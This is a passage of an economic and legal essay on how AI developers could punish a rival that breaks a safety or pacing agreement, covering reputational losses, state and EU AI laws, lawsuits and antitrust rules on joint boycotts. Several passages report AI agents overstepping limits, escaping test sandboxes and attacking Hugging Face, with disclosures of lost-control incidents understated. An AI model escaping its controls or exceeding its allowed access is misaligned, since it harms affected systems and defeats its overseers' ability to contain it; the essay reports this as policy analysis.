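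Only the charge about the February policy change resembles a breach of a restraint commitment. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic made the change openly. Announcing the change did not make the old promise any less broken, but it meant the signers revealed nothing new.

In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms, saying it had tried to make AI companies compete on safety and remained true to that vision. Amodei had answered similar criticism in October with specific decisions, pointing out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

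The share price is weak evidence of the statement's effect. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. On 19 November they opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they were trading at $82.59. *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) attributed the fall to a wider selloff of technology shares, in which Nvidia had just had its worst week since 2008. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) also pointed to Anthropic's heavy losses and investors' worries about spending on data centers.

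Economists normally isolate the effect of bad news by comparing a share's price movement with the movement expected from its past behavior. They can't do that here because the shares had never traded before the statement appeared. Investors had also already read in Anthropic's prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The statement may have lowered the price somewhat, but Anthropic still raised $93.5 billion.

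Anthropic did not postpone the sale either, and no published data yet link the statement to a change in its revenue or hiring. The company may be most vulnerable in recruitment. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and that some prominent members of that community now see the company as a threat. But with more than 5,000 employees, Anthropic depends on that community much less than it once did.

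The two verdicts on Anthropic also show how hard it is for outsiders to know whom to punish. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute's reviewers had ranked Anthropic first. He could believe, without contradiction, that Anthropic is both the most careful developer and far too reckless. But a customer who took the statement as a reason to switch would probably move to a company with a lower grade. Exposure tends to do the most harm to companies with a reputation for safety, because other companies have less of a reputation to lose.

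### What misconduct costs other firms

Better evidence comes from outside AI, where economists have studied hundreds of companies whose misconduct became public. They measure how far a company's market value falls when the news comes out, adjusting for movement in the market as a whole. They then subtract the fines and damages the company can expect to pay. The remainder is the *reputational loss*, the future profit investors expect the company to lose because customers, lenders and other partners trust it less.

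A company can lose far more from a damaged reputation than from legal penalties. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined 585 US companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out and about $3.08 more. Expected legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the additional loss and lost reputation for $2.71, about seven and a half times as much.

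Companies that polluted, by contrast, suffered almost no reputational loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 cases from 1980 to 2000 and found that the companies' market value fell by about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and cleanup costs.

The difference seems to depend on who the victims are. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared cases within a single industry, using penalties that UK regulators imposed on financial firms. The regulators announced nothing until they had finished investigating and set the fine, so the market learned of the misconduct and the penalty at the same time. The reputational loss averaged nearly nine times the fine, but it appeared only when the firm had wronged its customers or investors, with no measurable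 loss when the victims were third parties.

This makes sense if people punish a company mainly to protect themselves. A client whose bank has cheated other clients may be cheated next, but a shopper can disapprove of a factory that poisons a distant river and still trust its products.

Breaching a restraint agreement wrongs the developers that kept their word and endangers the public, but the defector's customers may get a better model sooner. Exposing the breach can also help the defector. Revealing that it has a secret and unusually powerful model partly advertises that model, and its investors may even be pleased, since the accusation implies that the company is ahead of its rivals.

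Regulators had established the facts in most of these cases, which a rival's accusation would not do, so AI companies may be punished even less. But an AI company's customers can also become its victims, for instance if its agents break into their systems. Governments and banks buy AI too, and may avoid a supplier that hides things from its evaluators. An accuser would therefore do more damage by showing that the defector had skipped security tests on a product than by showing that it had trained a model too fast.

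### Whether a rival would speak up

Exposure is one of the easier threats to carry out, because a single company can do it in a day without other developers' support. It is also hard to undo, because customers will still have read the charge even if the two companies later make peace and the accuser stops repeating it. The defector therefore needs to bargain before publication, when it can offer to return to the agreement in exchange for the accuser's silence.

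Accusing another company is riskier for a company that has committed breaches of its own. Suppose company B would gain 1 unit by exposing company A, because some of A's customers would switch to B. If A retaliated by publishing evidence of B's breaches, B would lose 3 units. B should therefore expose A only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below one in three. The chance is probably higher than that, because A would have little left to lose once it had been exposed.

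Google's competitors were in roughly this position in 2025. Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI had published its safety report on the Deep Research model weeks late, and that researchers had criticized Meta's report on Llama 4 as too thin. OpenAI also declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Either company could have criticized Google, but doing so would have invited questions about its own reports. If every member of an agreement has something to hide, fear of counter-accusations can deter them all from exposing one another.

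A company with a clean record may still hesitate to expose a rival if the public does not distinguish between developers. Bachmann and colleagues found in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023) that other German carmakers also lost sales in the United States after Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests. People who learn that one AI company has secretly broken a safety agreement may likewise trust all of them less. The accuser also risks a defamation suit if it is wrong, and publishing its evidence may break a promise of confidentiality.

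Developers could avoid many of these problems if their contracts required evaluators to publish any confirmed breach. An evaluator does not compete with the defector for customers and has no models for the defector to attack, and the companies could not trade its silence for favors. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents can also leave them with fewer of these decisions to make. Evaluators would still need protection from dismissal by the companies that chose them.

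## Calling for regulation and handing evidence to the state

Developers can also try to get a government to punish a defector. They can call for a new law, which would bind the whole industry, including the company that asked for it. Or they can give evidence of the breach to an authority that already has the power to act, which puts mainly the defector at risk.

New laws take a long time to come into force. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, took almost a year. Legislators introduced it on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill by the same senator. In Gan's example of a monitored pause, a breach had to be detected within about seven months for a response to matter. A law that developers request after a breach will therefore usually come too late to undo it, and the threat of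 such a law can deter only a company that cares about the years after it takes effect.

### When a company gains from a rule that binds it too

A threat to call for regulation is credible only if the caller would be better off with the rule. Suppose a law would require developers to monitor their models during training. Company A kept the restraint agreement and already does this, so the law would cost it only $10 million a year in extra reporting. Company B broke the agreement and would have to spend $50 million a year. If each company gains 40 cents of profit for every dollar the law adds to its rival's costs, because the rival raises its prices or releases models later, Company A would gain $20 million from B's added costs and end up $10 million a year better off, so its threat meets this condition.

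A pays $10 million and gains 0.4 × 50 = $20 million, for a net gain of $10 million. B pays $50 million and gains $4 million, for a net loss of $46 million. If A had not already been monitoring its models, it would also pay $50 million and would lose $30 million overall, so B could ignore the threat. When A gains 40 cents for every dollar the law costs B, A comes out ahead only if the law costs B more than 2.5 times as much as it costs A. If the two companies had mostly different customers and A gained only 10 cents, the law would have to cost B more than ten times as much.

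Calling for regulation makes a company look suspicious, because a company that wants safer AI may ask for the same law as one that wants weaker competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs by more.

OpenAI faced this suspicion in August 2026, when it asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had already adopted stronger safeguards at "great cost and delays to frontier research". This put it in the position of company A.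 Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the proposal could build a "moat" against smaller developers, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had made the same point when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot".

A law can also benefit the firm that calls for it and still be a weak punishment. In the two-firm example, each firm gets 4 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose B defects, and one period later a law forces both firms to hold back, at a compliance cost of 0.5 each per period. A then gets 3.5 per period instead of the 1 it would get if both raced, so it gains by asking for the law. But B gets 3.5 as well. Compared with keeping its word, B gains 2 once and loses only 0.5 in each later period. The law therefore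 deters B only if B's discount factor is at least 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, whereas the threat of racing deters B at 0.4 or above. If the law takes two periods to arrive and A holds back in the meantime, the law's threshold rises to about 0.89.

A law works as a punishment only if it treats the defector worse than the companies that kept their word. A fine for past conduct does this, but the law authorizing it usually has to exist before the breach.

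### What the existing laws reach

No current US state law sets a pace for AI development. State AI laws mostly punish companies for breaking their own published rules, hiding incidents or misleading people.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally, and to comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company that secretly broke a pacing limit would break the law if it had written the limit into its framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This could apply to a company that kept telling the public it was honoring a limit it had broken, even if it had promised to honor the limit only in a speech.

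However, a company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law does not stop it from openly dropping a promise to pause. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises.

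Developers could still use SB 53 by copying an agreed limit into their frameworks. A member could then leave the agreement lawfully, but it would have to announce its departure within a month. This would give companies a reason to defect openly, where the others could respond.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework without anyone noticing.

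The European Union's AI Act depends less on what a company has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could therefore act against a defector that took inadequate precautions because it was rushing. But the rules mainly cover models on the EU market, so they are much less useful against a company that keeps its fastest models for its own research.

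The table compares the largest fines with the income of a company that earns $20 billion a year, about the annual rate that OpenAI reported reaching in 2025.

| Law | Largest fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |
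| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 4 seconds |

If a breach raised this company's revenue by 10 percent for three months, it would bring in an extra $500 million. Even if punishment were certain, a court would have to find 500 violations of SB 53 for the fines to equal that amount. The maximum EU fine of $600 million would be enough only if the company thought it had at least an 83 percent chance of paying it. A breach that brought a lasting lead would be worth far more.

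The smallest fine in the table can grow the most, because courts may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 per violation, for a total of about $302 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise, but it can put the company under an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for breaking an earlier order on privacy.

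### Two accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 also alleged a violation of SB 53, because the law had made OpenAI's framework binding a few weeks earlier. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model could not work on its own for long periods, so in OpenAI's reading the disputed safeguards were unnecessary. But the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

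Only California's Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53's penalty clause, and the office would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December it had announced no action over the complaint. This does not clear OpenAI, but ten months without a public result gives little reassurance to a rival hoping that the law will punish a breach. The dispute also shows a weakness of enforcing rules that companies write for themselves, because OpenAI would have had no case to answer if it had clarified its wording before the release.

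SB 53 was even less useful when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but KQED reported that the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

California eventually sued on 16 November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping and broke its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents but publicly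 disclosed only 27.

Besides fines, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order the company to end the violations. These remedies could hurt OpenAI much more than the fines in SB 53. An order against testing powerful models without proper safeguards might slow the company down directly, which a fine does not do. But the state filed its suit four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years.

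Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General has gone further by also seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A fine the company can easily afford may worry its chief executive more if he has to pay part of it himself. Neither state has proved its allegations yet, and neither case concerns a broken restraint agreement, but both show that an attorney general can try to build a legal case on a company's public safety assurances without a new AI law.

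### What a rival can contribute

Authorities have powers that rivals lack, but they often don't know what to look for. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A former employee, evaluator or competitor who knew which training run to ask about could save investigators months.

SB 53 protects some of the people who might have this knowledge. A developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, or use contracts to silence them. The law does not give this protection to outside evaluators, who would need a similar right in their agreements with the companies. California also lets developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. Training a model faster than agreed would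 not count as such an incident, so a rival with evidence of it would have to go to the Attorney General.

A rival may find it easier to give evidence to an authority than to publish it. SB 53 exempts incident reports and employees' disclosures from California's public records law, partly because they may contain dangerous details. A competitor's tip would not automatically get the same protection, but an investigator can examine technical evidence that would be unsafe to publish. The authority then decides whether to bring a case, so the defector can't end an investigation just by settling with the company that reported it.

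A company that reports a rival to the state should expect investigators to ask about its own conduct soon afterward. When California sued OpenAI, the company complained that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That is a weak defense, but it gives the state a reason to look at the other labs. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes by their own models within days of OpenAI's (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The FTC was also reportedly about to widen an investigation of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

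Companies could make a breach easier to prosecute by making their promises to an authority. In October 2025, OpenAI made concessions to California's Attorney General to get its restructuring approved. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a report by Politico, describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If developers put a pacing limit into such agreements, a state could enforce it without having to show that anyone had been misled. The developers would have to accept enforcement by the state as well as by their fellow members.

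### What Congress might add

On 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act under a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Earlier that month, the Senate had blocked a bill for an AI "kill switch" when its Republican sponsor, John Kennedy, tried the same procedure (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

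A broader proposal would have given developers a much stronger partner in the government. Senators from both parties discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could also have blocked unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), so a developer that broke an agreement in order to release a model might have been stopped from releasing it. But the talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold doubted that a bill would appear before the midterm elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

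The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a separate House draft would suspend them for three years. Developers that ask Congress for help could therefore lose the penalties that state laws already provide. That would be a good trade if the new federal law included a power to block releases, but a bad one if it only required reporting.

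Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Their leaders can then schedule ordinary votes, so a bill like Warner's will not need every senator's consent. It will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto, and so far he has preferred a voluntary accord. Legislation is more likely than it was in September, but nobody can promise a would-be defector that it will pass.

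### A regulator in the background

Even if a regulator rarely acts, its presence can make companies take one another's criticism more seriously. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years in the 1980s, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

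INPO's criticism carried more weight after the shutdown. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board that management's recovery plan was inadequate, and within months the chairman and the president had left. The board could hardly ignore INPO while the company needed the regulator's permission to restart the plant. We cannot know how much the letter added to the pressure of the shutdown, but INPO's earlier warnings had achieved little without that pressure.

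INPO doesn't tell the regulator everything, because operators might stop being frank with its inspectors if it did. It gave the regulator some safety reports on condition that they stay confidential, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold them from the public. AI evaluators could similarly let a company correct a minor lapse privately, and go to the authorities only if the company refuses or has hidden a serious breach. Any grace period would have to be short, because a developer trying to win a race might use it to get further ahead.

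The threat of a future law can also push companies to regulate themselves. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, 1998) models the bargain between a polluter and a regulator. If a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 30 percent chance of passing, the company should be willing to spend up to $30 million on voluntary measures that would prevent it. If the chance falls to 10 percent, that limit falls to $10 million. By this logic, blocking a bill makes voluntary restraint less attractive to companies, even though their legal duties stay the same.

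Evidence from pollution fits the model. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions fell faster in US states where more people belonged to environmental groups and companies therefore had more reason to expect strict laws. Membership is only a rough measure of the threat of regulation, since these groups can also pressure companies directly.

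Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined whether US industrial plants that had promised to police themselves did so. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Fear of a law may therefore be enough to get AI developers to sign an agreement, but getting them to keep it may require regular inspection.

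In September 2026 three state legislators, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). But the threat of a general law is a poorly targeted way to hold a pact together, because the law would also burden the companies that kept to it. Suppose that a law would cost each of five companies $100 million, and that one company's breach raises the chance of the law from 20 to 50 percent. The expected cost of the breach is $30 million for the defector and $120 million for the other four companies combined.

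A law could instead put the extra burden on companies that break the industry's rules. US children's privacy law works somewhat like this. The FTC approves industry programs and treats websites that follow an approved program's rules as complying with the law, but a company that leaves its program must satisfy the FTC directly. If Congress gave a similar role to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, an expelled developer would face government inspectors, while the remaining members would not.

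## Antitrust limits on punishing together

Exclusion hurts a defector most when every other developer takes part. But US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and companies that jointly punish a rival can violate that law even if their aim is safety. They may then owe the rival damages. Jointly punishing a breach is also evidence that the companies had an agreement.

### The lawsuit over pacing

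Amodei's call for pacing led to a lawsuit within six days. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI (named in the complaint as SpaceXAI). They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they seek an injunction and triple damages. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is before a federal court in Northern California (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

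These plaintiffs rely on what executives said in public, whereas cartel cases usually depend on secret dealings. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and other executives' replies as acceptances. Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint and do not call the companies' safety concerns fake.

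The plaintiffs also say the companies' own statements show that they knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed its existing safety collaboration with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Altman as saying only that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could mean safety checks that do not slow anyone down.

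The alleged harm is that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would under competition. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes a year of service worth 5 percent less to them. Each loses $12, for a total of $120 million, and triple damages come to $360 million. In a federal antitrust case, a single defendant may have to pay the whole amount and cannot force the others to contribute. The plaintiffs concede, however, that no effect on products is visible yet, because the alleged agreement is recent.

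By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. No ruling had been reported by early December.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only when separate companies act together. A company acting alone may develop as slowly as it likes, and it can usually refuse to deal with anyone. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse to sell. Companies with monopoly power have less freedom, because Section 2 prohibits some ways of using that power against rivals.

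Competitors can form an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could form an agreement simply by each going along with the plan, knowing that it needed the others. The case helps the *Buist* plaintiffs, who also describe an open invitation to a small group of rivals. But *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior is not enough if each company might have chosen it independently.

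The *Buist* plaintiffs have good evidence that rivals endorsed the same idea, but much weaker evidence that they accepted a limit, since neither Amodei's essay nor Altman's reply set one. The case would be considerably stronger if the developers had agreed on a numerical limit and a list of penalties. Such terms make a restraint agreement easier to enforce, but also easier to prove in court.

Even a threat to compete can cause legal trouble. In 2004, Valassis and News America were the only two US publishers of a type of newspaper coupon insert. Valassis's chief executive told analysts on a conference call that the company would stop using low prices to win News America's customers, but would start again if News America did not do the same. The FTC accused Valassis of inviting collusion, without alleging that News America had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006, so no court ruled on the FTC's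 theory.

The Valassis threat closely resembles grim trigger. An AI developer that loses patience may lawfully race, but it takes a legal risk if it tells competitors beforehand that it will hold back only as long as they do. Anthropic's conditional safety commitments are easier to defend because they concern precautions against catastrophe and the company published them as its own policy. Still, a lawyer might advise a developer to keep its threat vague, which would weaken it as a deterrent.

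### When excluding a rival is illegal

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal *per se*, so a plaintiff need not prove harm to competition and the companies cannot defend the agreement by offering a justification. Most others fall under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by improving a product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

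The plaintiffs in *Buist* describe pacing as a limit on output and quality, a type of restraint that courts have long condemned. But judges generally reserve per se treatment for practices they know well, and they have little experience with agreements to slow a technology because it might be dangerous. They may therefore apply the rule of reason. The developers could then offer justifications for the agreement, but they might not be allowed to rely on safety, the one they care about most.

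A group boycott, or joint refusal to deal, can fall into either category. *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants AI developers to police each other. The Guild's members designed and made dresses. To stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, they refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy, and fined members that broke its rules. Its members sold more than 60 percent of the women's garments in the higher price range, and more than 12,000 retailers had signed agreements to cooperate.

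The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if copying violated state law. It objected that the Guild had set up a private government with its own courts. A pact among AI developers with inspectors, a tribunal and a joint refusal to supply violators could look much the same, although violating it could endanger lives, unlike copying a dress.

The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A bulk-buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops expelled one member, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but no longer received a share of its profits. The Court held that an expulsion like this is illegal per se only if the cooperative has market power or controls something that companies need to compete. Otherwise the rule of reason applies.

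Under this test, the law most readily permits the exclusions that hurt the defector least. Removing a developer from the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks would probably fall under the rule of reason, because xAI has built frontier models without being a member. A joint refusal by cloud providers to rent computing power to the developer would be much riskier legally, because the developer might be unable to replace it in time.

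The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same problem. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner, and that gas companies would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. If insurers or cloud providers agreed not to serve any AI developer without a certificate, the authority would need objective tests and a fair procedure for denying certificates.

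### Why safety is a difficult defense

Developers would answer that they punished a rival to prevent a catastrophe. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) limits this defense. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that made structures unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to weigh this danger. It held that companies may defend an agreement by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

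The argument for pacing, that competition makes AI developers careless, is uncomfortably close to the one that failed. Developers would do better to argue that customers want reliable AI but cannot test it themselves, so common standards improve the product and help the market work. This is a good defense of shared tests, but a weaker defense of a limit on how fast a company may develop models for its own use.

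Lower courts have sometimes been more flexible. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the government challenged an agreement among MIT and the Ivy League universities to give financial aid only to students who needed it. A federal appeals court ordered the trial judge to give more weight to the universities' argument that the agreement made it easier for poorer students to attend. AI developers could cite the case, but universities that give financial aid are more sympathetic defendants than companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

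### How a lawsuit can cancel a punishment

A company boycotted by its rivals can sue them and, if it wins, collect three times its losses. It could probably sue even if it had once belonged to the restraint agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968) that taking part in an unlawful scheme does not automatically bar a claim. Some courts still reject claims from plaintiffs that were equally responsible for the scheme.

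Suppose that a boycott costs the defector L and that it has a probability p of winning. Its expected damages are 3pL, so its expected loss after the lawsuit is

L − 3pL = L(1 − 3p).

If the defector has a one in three chance of winning treble damages, its expected loss from exclusion is zero. A smaller chance may also be enough to undermine deterrence. Suppose a developer would gain $150 million from a breach and lose $300 million from exclusion. The threat of exclusion deters it if it has no prospect of damages. But with a 20 percent chance of winning in court, it can expect $180 million in damages, which reduces its loss to $120 million and makes the breach profitable. The loyal developers would expect to pay that $180 million, in addition to whatever the exclusion costs them. This calculation leaves out legal fees and years of delay, and a defector short of cash might not survive long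 enough to collect. Even so, legal doubt about a punishment can make the defector fear it less and the punishers less willing to carry it out.

### What competitors may ask of the government

Under the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would ruin a rival. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads ran a joint publicity campaign, partly through groups that appeared independent, to obtain laws against truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to efforts to influence legislation. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this reasoning to lobbying executive officials, and the Court later extended it to petitions to agencies and courts.

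AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for limits on training, or jointly give the California Attorney General evidence that a rival lied about its safety practices. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

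The antitrust protection for jointly petitioning the government does not cover sham petitions, such as a baseless complaint that companies file only to burden a competitor with the proceedings. It also does not cover economic pressure that companies use to get the government's attention. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, had jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They were free to lobby together for higher fees, but the Supreme Court held their boycott illegal per se. AI developers may likewise ask together for a law against a defector, but may not agree to stop doing business with it until Congress passes one.

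Lobbying a private standards body is also riskier than lobbying a legislature. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire safety association and paid for them to attend its annual meeting. The recruits helped vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit, by 394 votes to 390. Many states routinely copied the association's code into law, but the Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability. Developers that used the Standards Authority to disadvantage a rival could not rely on *Noerr* merely because a government might later adopt the Authority's rules.

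The First Amendment gives competitors some protection when they expose a rival together, but less if they also agree to stop doing business with it. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Prosocial Cartels?*, Singh (2026) argues that companies that coordinate for both commercial and social reasons, as in some advertiser boycotts, should not get constitutional immunity, and that courts should judge them under the rule of reason. This approach seems right for AI developers too, since a company can sincerely fear a reckless competitor and still profit from weakening it.

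The table applies these rules to each punishment.

| Punishment | One developer acting alone | Developers acting by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Return to racing | Lawful | Racing is lawful, but a joint threat to race is evidence of an agreement to hold back |
| End safety cooperation | Usually lawful | Some risk, greater if the defector needs the help to compete |
| Expel from an industry body | Not available | Some risk, greater if business depends on membership |
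| Cut off computing power | Usually lawful if contracts allow it | High risk of an illegal boycott |
| Publish evidence of a breach | Lawful if accurate | Low risk, unless they also agree not to deal with the defector |
| Ask for a law or report to an authority | Protected | Protected if the request is genuine |

Developers can safely impose only slow or fairly mild punishments together. To respond quickly and severely, they have to act separately, which brings back the problem of each waiting for another to take on the burden.

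Independent evaluators offer a partial solution. If an evaluator publishes a finding that a company has broken its own safety policy, each competitor can decide for itself whether to keep sharing research with that company. Several may reach the same decision without having agreed on it. But if each developer promises to cut off any company the evaluator names, on the understanding that the others will do the same, a court could still find a boycott.

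### Whether developers need an exemption

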